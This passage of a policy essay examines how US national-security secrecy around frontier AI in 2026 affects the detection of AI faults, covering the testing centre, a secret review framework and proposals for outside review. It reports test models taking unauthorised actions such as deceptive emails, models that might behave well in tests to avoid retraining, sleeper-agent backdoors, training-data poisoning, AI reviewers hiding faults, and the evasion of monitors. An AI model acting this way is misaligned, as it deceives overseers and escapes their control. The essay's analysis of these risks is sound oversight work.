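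There are also practical reasons to keep such tests secret, whether or not those reasons influenced the White House. A test becomes less useful once its questions are public, because developers may train on them by accident or on purpose. A developer who knew the exact threshold could keep a model just below it, and a list of what a model can attack might help an attacker.

The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, questioned whether CISA could do its share of the work. The agency had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. That could leave the NSA with more of the work than the order suggests.

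### The national security memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued three days after the order, covers how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. Much of it concerns buying commercial models faster. It also calls for a classified annex within 90 days, by early September. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, which NSPM-11 replaced, also had a classified annex.

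Several other provisions would have frontier developers work more closely with security agencies. Within 120 days, defence, energy and intelligence officials were to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the companies' technology from theft. The government could share intelligence about threats, help secure data centres, attack a company's systems in joint exercises to find weaknesses, and help vet its personnel. The memorandum does not define vetting, which could mean anything from a check for foreign ties to something close to a security clearance.

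Officials also had 90 days to write a plan for computing power, including high-security AI computing sites and a test range for national-security uses of AI. Both depend on funding from Congress. Another provision calls for standard ways to test the AI systems these agencies use, with publication only "where appropriate".

As safeguards, the memorandum requires agencies to use reliable and controllable systems, obey civil liberties law and hold commanders responsible for doing so. It also directs them to make sure that no company can disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. None of these provisions classifies a company's commercial research.

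### The testing centre stops publishing

Until June, the government's main AI testing body was a small, mostly unclassified office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May the center signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

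The centre published some of its results. Its parent institute's website lists an April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the centre's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not require it to tell the public about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the new executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of that story, the instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group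 work the centre was already doing, while a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans.

Members of both parties objected. In a letter of 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and accepted that foreign governments might try to steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that the centre's reports helped researchers and companies, and that businesses had learned from its work on DeepSeek about security flaws in Chinese models. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports.

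The centre was losing leaders at the same time. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. NDTV reported that Fall resigned, while Khanna's letter cites public reports that the White House forced him out. In May the Commerce Department also took down a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explaining why.

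### Closer to the White House

On 29 September Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The centre's lines of authority were also changing. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official mentioned problems with coordination.

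According to an Associated Press investigation carried on 8 November in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP's sources were two former officials who declined to be named. The centre still had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart.

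Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had created a "Super Intelligence Force" and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

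Both news reports describe a change in who supervises the testers, but neither shows that the White House has altered a test result. The evidence for the informal arrangement comes from anonymous accounts.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). On 4 August, the administration reviewed the framework with leading AI companies but did not publish it. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share a document with the public just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

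People familiar with the framework described parts of it to reporters. According to Nolan, it covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security, though one source said officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Officials from several agencies review the model in a high-security environment and log access to it. The company's own employees have only limited access during the review.

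Officials also reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. If so, the review would not cover most of the time a company spends using a model internally. For example, a developer that used a model for six months before release might submit it only a month or two before launch. The order lets companies consult the government about models still under development, so some conversations could start earlier.

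Participation is voluntary, but the government has other ways to stop a release. In June, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. NDTV reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later and said the company had addressed the government's safety concerns. Other developers may remember that when officials invite them to take part.

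People on both sides of the debate over regulation have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, said a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer models that appeared to have government approval. Semafor reported that in September more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give oversight to a civilian agency instead.

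### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the group wanted to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority supports it. Allen also writes that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order's text disclaims that power, so the claim is hard to judge without seeing the framework.

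The government soon produced 132 pages of records, but the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus thought they revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). In mid-September the two sides agreed to narrow the request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response. The table is based on the description of the government's letter in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

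| Records withheld | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protection for internal or presidential discussions |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May, that discusses legal authority | 7 | Protection for internal or presidential discussions and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the same 2015 law, and confidential business information |

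The government explained that it drew its list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists companies had submitted. This is an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy, and it holds even for people who want the framework itself published. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presents the refusal as coming despite the September agreement.

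The national security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified, and it is unclear whether the framework qualifies. The executive order classified the tests but not the framework, and the official who spoke to Axios in August seemed to be describing an unclassified document. The official may have been speaking loosely, or only parts of the framework may have been classified. The government may also have classified it later. Its rules allow this after someone has requested a document, but only if a senior official approves each case. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by 6 November.

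### What is not classified

Most frontier AI research is still unclassified commercial work. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. OpenAI's plans for its next commercial model do not normally qualify. If the NSA tests that model, the government can classify the results, but the model remains private property.

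Two older laws can impose secrecy on private work. The Atomic Energy Act can make nuclear weapon designs secret even if a private company or its AI model produces them. The other law still lets the government put secrecy orders on private patent applications, as it did during the Second World War. Neither law covers AI research in general, but the Atomic Energy Act has already affected how developers test their models. Anthropic's staff could not safely check whether its model Claude was able to reveal nuclear secrets without knowing some themselves, so from 2024 specialists at the government's nuclear weapons agency ran the tests in a Top Secret setting. In 2025 Anthropic and the agency announced a filter to detect dangerous nuclear conversations, which Anthropic could use without learning the secrets behind it.

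Companies also publish a good deal about safety. Major releases usually come with a long report on the model's abilities, dangerous behaviour and safeguards. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, though they may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

Some embarrassing information about frontier models is also public. OpenAI's researchers described the Hugging Face break-in at a hacker conference. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that in July two models it was testing had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. According to Nolan, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet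 access and turned off important safeguards, and it said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours.

Much less is public about models before release. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

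## What would national-security secrecy do to error detection in AI?

National-security secrecy could hide much more than the risk summaries that California keeps confidential. A government that imposed it on frontier AI could withhold test results, incident reports and the models themselves, and prosecute people who disclosed them. The damage to error detection would depend on how obvious AI faults are and who could still look for them.

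### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's promise of silence, argued in a 2025 AI Futures Project essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, that developers should not build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret. He defined AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo first predicted that the developer's leaders would hide an AGI while using it to speed up their own research, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and an order to stop. He guessed that developers typically announced a new ability three to nine months after it first existed, and he expected that delay to grow. Automation would also make the secret easier to keep, because the project would need fewer people and so fewer could reveal it.

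He expected that, as a result, only a few dozen people would have the job of checking whether the latest models were trustworthy.

A similarly small group of company leaders and officials would then judge their warnings. Kokotajlo thought the company would bring in the White House early, because a president who already knew about the project would see a whistleblower as a traitor. But the president would lack the expertise to assess the safety evidence, and officials would invite few outside experts because any of them might leak. This group might have to decide, for example, whether to spend months redesigning a model that already seemed to behave well so that people could monitor its reasoning. Kokotajlo compared such decisions to the wartime debate about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but expected them to rely more on speculation than that debate did, and less on calculation.

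Kokotajlo then argued that some AI faults might lead a system to stop people from noticing or fixing them, a problem with no parallel in the history of bombs and reactors. A model that had learned a goal its developers did not intend might behave well in tests to avoid being retrained. He expected hurried development to produce at least a few such faults, and thought even one could be catastrophic in a system more capable than the people overseeing it.

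He concluded that the group would most likely end up with misaligned superhuman systems, with goals or effects their developers should not have accepted, while believing them to be safe. He gave rough probabilities for different kinds of misalignment, but these add up to only 95% and their labels don't match his list, so they are useful mainly as a sign that he thought misalignment much more likely than not.

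Kokotajlo also worried that if the group's systems worked perfectly, it could use them to seize power. This political danger could affect the correction of errors too. Leaders who had taken reckless risks might fear a trial if they gave up control, which would give them a reason to keep the evidence hidden.

The parts of the argument about people fit the historical record fairly well. The White House restricted legal review of its surveillance program to one lawyer, and a handful of physicists settled the question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The claim about self-concealing faults is newer, and the evidence for it is mixed.

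### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, has written a book about a related problem, which she calls the "double black box". *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025) describes the outer box as the traditional secrecy of national security work and the inner box as the AI system, whose decisions even its creators may be unable to explain.

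Deeks was mainly concerned with holding the government accountable when its security agencies use AI, whereas Kokotajlo was writing about how companies build it. Patel (2025) notes in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* that most of the agencies' work takes place in classified settings. Congress is supposed to check that work for the public, but Just Security's *The Double Black Box* lists thin staffing among the obstacles.

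AI models are hard to interpret, which makes it harder to recover from a period of secrecy. When Patrick Philbin got access to the NSA surveillance program in 2003, he could compare his predecessor's legal opinions with the law. NSA engineers could trace phone records through each part of their computer system. But a reviewer who gets access to a secret AI model may have its weights, its training records and every answer it has given, and still be unable to tell why it recommended an action. She would need to run experiments on the model, so a board that received only written briefings would learn little.

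Publishing an AI model lets outsiders test it in situations that its developers did not think of. This matters when nobody can read a fault directly from the model's design, because people then have to find it by watching what the model does in many situations. A public model can still be just as hard to explain as a secret one.

### The case for military-grade security

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy. Yet in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), he argued that the United States should treat the most dangerous models as state secrets. He thought AI laboratories resembled private nuclear facilities more than drug companies, because foreign intelligence services were already targeting them.

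He proposed three tiers of rules. Developers of low-risk models would face almost none. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose safety information and evaluate their models, while the state enforced secrecy for weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, the government would classify the models and the methods for building them, audit the data centres, and require staff to hold clearances. A model's tier would depend on factors such as its ability to plan, act without supervision and resist attempts to change its goals.

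Arnold drew on a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. The report also described how hackers could reconstruct the design of a small model by measuring how much power its hardware used.

Theft would do the most damage before a model's release, because the thief would have the model months before the public. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) cites a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation. The lowest level should stop amateur hackers, and the highest should stop the best-equipped governments. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level two. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers designed models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

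Stolen weights could also be more immediately useful than a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union still had to make plutonium after Klaus Fuchs gave it plans for the implosion bomb. A thief with a model's weights needs only enough suitable computers to run the model. The developer can't recall the stolen copy or repair its faults.

Security can prevent errors as well as theft. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's behaviour by adding as few as 100 corrupted examples to its training data. If a spy did this to a model that helped train later ones, the fault could spread to them. Vetting staff and restricting who can change the data would make such sabotage harder.

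A secure project could still use outside experts. The JASON scientists reviewed secret nuclear work, and an AI project could likewise give academics security clearances to review its models. The government may already be doing some of this checking itself. VandeHei (December 2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He considered the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models. If his account is right, officials are finding reasons to stop some models without any public involvement. But he did not name the models or their faults, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officials caught real dangers or made mistakes.

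AI companies already hide a great deal, so national-security secrecy should also be compared with their current practices. OpenAI restricted knowledge of its o1 model to selected staff without any government order. A company can turn away most inspectors, but a government that ran or paid for the work could require inspections. It could also let engineers from several developers read one another's incident reports, which companies now have commercial reasons to withhold. Government control of private research could therefore reduce secrecy from overseers while increasing secrecy from the public. But it would increase secrecy from overseers too if officials used special access programs to keep Congress and inspectors out.

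### Can AI do the reviewing?

An AI developer can run thousands of copies of a capable model to read code, search logs and test other models without giving anyone else a clearance. This is a serious answer to Kokotajlo's worry that only a few dozen people would check for errors. The physicists who studied whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air had no way to add a thousand qualified colleagues.

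However, the copies would share their weaknesses. Suppose an AI model cannot detect 30% of errors, and enough copies of it find all the rest. In the earlier model of human reviewers, 20 people who shared an assumption missed 42% of errors. If the people's misses are unrelated to the AI model's, the two groups together would miss only about 13%. Adding more copies would not reduce that figure, but adding an AI model from another developer might.

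The calculation assumes that the AI reviewers are trying to find the fault. If the model under review has learned to hide something, copies of it used as reviewers may hide the same thing. A secure project would have to test its AI reviewers first, for example by planting known faults and counting how many they reported. But a model that reports planted faults might still ignore its own.

### Do AI faults show themselves quickly?

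Some AI faults appear as quickly as the Corona satellite's did, but others may stay hidden for years, as those in the old nuclear bombs did.

Secrecy does little harm when a fault is obvious within minutes, as many are. If a model writes software that does not run, the developer's staff will notice even if no one outside has heard of the model.

Harmful actions by AI agents have also been fairly visible so far. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, found that current models still seemed relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents had left a lot of evidence in logs and the models' written reasoning. In one case he cited, an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that.

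This counts against Kokotajlo's argument as a description of AI in 2026, though he was writing about more capable systems. Rein himself warned that monitoring will help only while AI agents cannot tamper with it, and he wanted developers to protect their logging tools as carefully as their most sensitive systems. The record would also not include anything an AI had successfully concealed.

A rare fault is harder to catch. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. A team that runs 10,000 test conversations has a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the public has ten million conversations with the model each day, the model will give about 100 such answers daily, and somebody is likely to complain. Keeping the model secret would remove this warning, but would also spare the public the dangerous answers. A developer whose own agents performed millions of tasks a day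 might find the fault anyway, if someone was checking their work.

More testing may not help if the fault needs a trigger. In 2024 researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that passed safety tests but misbehaved under specific conditions. A million ordinary conversations would not reveal the fault if none met those conditions. The Mark 39 bomb's arming switch posed a similar problem. Someone has to think of the right condition or find a way to detect the fault inside the model, and a small group of people with similar training is less likely to do either than a larger, more varied group.

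A faulty AI model is easier to correct than a faulty bomb in at least one respect. A developer can replace the model on its own computers, and every customer who uses it there gets the new version, whereas the Air Force had to refit weapons one at a time. But replacing the model does not fix stolen copies or similar faults in other companies' models, which is one reason secrecy between developers matters as well as secrecy from the public.

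### What outsiders found in 2026

In June 2026 Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 model. The report led the government to order Anthropic to suspend access to the model. Because the model was on sale, people outside Anthropic could test safeguards that its staff had judged good enough for release.

Far fewer people could check the report. According to Peak of Trending's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026), an unsigned blog post and so a weak source, the only outside expert who read it was Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company. She concluded that the technique had not broken the safeguards at all. If she was right, the government acted on a misreading. Other specialists might have caught that misreading or, if she was wrong, explained why. Publishing the technique could have helped attackers, but officials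 could have shown the report to a dozen vetted experts instead of relying on a company to show it to one.

Companies have given some outsiders deeper access by private agreement. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the gaps that affected its working safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

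In a similar exercise at Anthropic, one evaluator spent three weeks attacking some of the monitoring and security systems described in the company's existing document on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. He had substantial access to internal systems and could question staff. METR (2026) reported that he found new weaknesses, but none that severely undermined the document's main claims.

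Both exercises support the view that a few outsiders can find faults without the public seeing everything. But both depended on the companies' consent, and a company can decline the next request or narrow its scope. Under classification, a company might need the government's permission even to ask outsiders for help.

### Two kinds of secrecy about cryptography

In late 2026 there was also a rare chance to compare published and withheld discoveries from the same developer. On 16 November Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers results that an unreleased AI model had found about lattices, the mathematical grids behind some of the new ciphers meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic published the results on 30 November.

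The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. CIRG is a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

The main result was a method for attacking certain lattices with a quantum computer. If *n* measures the size of the lattice's basic building block, the work required grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. Making the block larger therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed. But the US government's current standards use a fixed block of 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks. CIRG calculated that breaking even the weakest versions of these standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Previously known attacks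 would take much less work, though still far more than anyone could do.

The panel also expected researchers to improve the attack soon and recommended developing standards based on other kinds of mathematics. Its members had used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate the resources it would need, so AI was already helping human reviewers.

Others could also check the result. Within a day, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, explained why the attack did not break lattice cryptography. By 4 December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had published a similar judgement.

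The details of the other discoveries stayed secret. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI consulted the US government about what to disclose and when before they jointly announced the weaknesses in internet cryptography on 5 December. They did not name the algorithms, explain their methods or give exact dates. Briefed officials could examine the mathematics, but other cryptographers could not.

On 2 December the NSA urged agencies and companies to upgrade their encryption immediately, and on the same day it joined other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true, since replacing encryption takes years. But Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the apparently mixed messages left cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger. The price of Bitcoin fell sharply while investors tried to work out what the warnings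 meant.

The two cases don't test secrecy fairly, because the published attack was harmless in practice and the withheld attacks may not be. Users can't replace weak encryption quickly, so publishing a practical attack could leave them exposed for years. Anthropic had also kept the lattice results private for two weeks before publishing them. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argued that waiting to communicate can be the responsible choice.

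An earlier case shows how delaying publication can work. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the company first had outside academics check the result, gave government and industry partners advance copies, and agreed on the timing with HAWK's developers. HAWK was still a candidate standard, so its developers could respond before it was widely used.

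Restrictions on research go further than delaying publication. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked AI companies to pause work that might help break encryption, partly because officials feared China could steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reported that the NSA was also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work with AI.

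*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepted the need for careful disclosure but opposed slowing research. Goldwasser credited decades of open inquiry and attempted attacks for the strength of modern cryptography, and doubted that anyone could confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her point about open scrutiny fits the history of the Advanced Encryption Standard.

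CIRG also wanted AI companies to report their failed attempts to break systems, including what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put in. A cipher that survives a month of attacks by the best AI models deserves more trust than one nobody has tested, but users can't tell the two apart if companies publish only their successes.

Claims about AI safety will rarely be this easy to check. A cryptographer can judge a claim with some confidence by following a proof or testing a method on a small example. No comparable proof exists that a large AI model has safe goals. Open review would probably take longer and produce more disputes than it did for lattices, but a developer could still learn from those disputes which of its assumptions other experts doubted.

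### What would a rival learn?

Kokotajlo and Arnold agreed that developers should protect the weights of dangerous models, but disagreed about how much other information should be public. Kokotajlo wanted people to see what the latest systems can do and how their developers justify using them, while Arnold thought transparency could not protect a laboratory from spies.

Part of this disagreement concerns what China already knows. Kokotajlo expected Chinese intelligence to learn about a secret AGI project anyway, just as Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project. On that assumption, hiding safety tests mostly excludes American reviewers. Arnold cited evidence that Chinese spies probably have access to important AI research, but concluded that laboratories need better protection. If his measures worked, publishing a developer's abilities and safeguards would reveal more to China than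 it does now. But secure data centres and staff vetting would help even if developers kept publishing safety results.

The effect of secrecy also depends on whether developers can explain why a model is safe without revealing how to build it. They can keep the training method secret and still report that the model refused 99% of dangerous requests in a test. Explaining why it should keep refusing in a new situation is harder, because the answer may depend on how they trained it. A public account could therefore omit the evidence reviewers most need, and reviewers with security clearances would have to examine that evidence privately.

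Different remedies repair different steps between noticing a mistake and fixing it everywhere.

| Remedy | Step it mainly repairs | What it could reveal to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety cases | Working out what a warning means, and putting pressure on managers to act | The model's abilities and the safeguards its developer relies on |
| Access for thousands of researchers | Noticing faults | What the model can do, and answers for training an imitation |
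| Cleared review boards | Working out what a warning means | Little, unless a member leaks |
| Reports on undisclosed models | Telling overseers that there is something to check | The developer's lead if the reports are public, and little if they stay confidential |
| SB 53's reports on internal use | Reporting risks to someone outside the company | Little, unless someone breaks into the state's files |
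| Incident sharing | Spreading a repair to other developers | Ways to attack models that still have the fault |
| Declassification dates | Spreading lessons to later programs | Older methods that a slower rival may still want |

### Letting outsiders look

Kokotajlo proposed several of these measures. He wanted company leaders to promise never to train AGI in secret, and to publish the test scores of their best internal models once those models passed a set level. Each company would also publish and update a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The public could comment on it, and employees could criticise it without asking permission.

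He also wanted at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to every model a company was still using internally. They would query the models over the internet and never receive the weights. He estimated that his proposals would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

Wide access is most useful for rare and subtle faults. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of spotting a fault, 200 reviewers will almost certainly catch it, and another 9,800 add almost nothing. If the chance is 0.01%, 200 reviewers have a 2% chance of catching it between them, and 10,000 have a 63% chance. Wide access would also bring in people with unusual backgrounds, who might notice something that the developer's staff all overlook.

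Wide access also makes it easier for a rival to use the model. If one in 1,000 approved researchers secretly worked for a rival, a group of 10,000 would have a more than 99.99% chance of including at least one. A developer should therefore assume that a rival can use the model, and limit how many answers each person can collect. Monitoring would help the developer catch people gathering answers to train an imitation, but it would not stop a rival from learning what the model could do.

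Kokotajlo accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thought safety cases would mostly tell China things its spies already knew or that would not help it build AI faster. That is plausible for a list of test results, but less so for a detailed description of safeguards, which an attacker could search for gaps. A developer might therefore publish the main argument and show the details only to vetted reviewers.

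Review boards with clearances can see those details, and in the reviewer model a small group with full access can do better than a much larger one split into compartments. For AI, full access would have to include running the AI model, reading its logs and questioning the engineers. A clearance alone would not be enough, since JASON has had to find new sponsors and the nuclear safety board lost its quorum. The board would also need steady funding and some power to delay a dangerous use. Slow vetting is a greater problem in AI than in nuclear weapons, because a reviewer who waits six months for a clearance may start after the developer has replaced the model.

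### Reporting what the public cannot see

Delaney and Acharya wanted the government to require companies to report on their most capable internal models, how staff use them, and how the companies protect them, because a review board can't ask for a model it doesn't know about. They also proposed that the federal testing centre examine models earlier, and suggested that clearances for key staff might be appropriate where models affect national security. They saw the time before release as useful because security firms could use an unreleased model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers got anything similar.

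California's SB 53 already requires some reporting of this kind. The largest developers must publish plans that cover catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state confidential summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

The law also requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include one close to what Kokotajlo fears, where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

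These duties help with reporting problems more than with noticing them. A developer has to recognise the deception before it can report it, and it writes its own assessment of internal risks. The state office may have no one who can challenge that assessment. National-security secrecy could weaken the law further, because a developer could not lawfully send classified findings to state officials who lack clearances. The federal government would then need a replacement, such as a confidential report to an inspector whose staff understand AI.

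From 2027 the California office must also publish an anonymised summary of incidents once a year. That may help researchers see patterns, but it is too slow to warn a company whose model has the same weakness now. The nuclear industry's INPO sends warnings directly to other plants, and AI developers could do the same through a body with access to their incident records. Its warnings could describe the kind of fault and how to test for it while leaving out the exact attack steps. Competitors would still learn something about one another's weaknesses, so they might agree to share only if all of them had to.

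Some lessons would have to stay secret for longer. If the government had classified a report on GPT-4's faults in March 2023, the usual ten-year limit could have kept it from other developers until 2033. A shorter limit could start when the developer repairs the fault, and an official would have to give written reasons for extending it. The start date would be harder to set for a fault that also affected stolen or freely downloadable models, because nobody could be sure that every copy had the repair.
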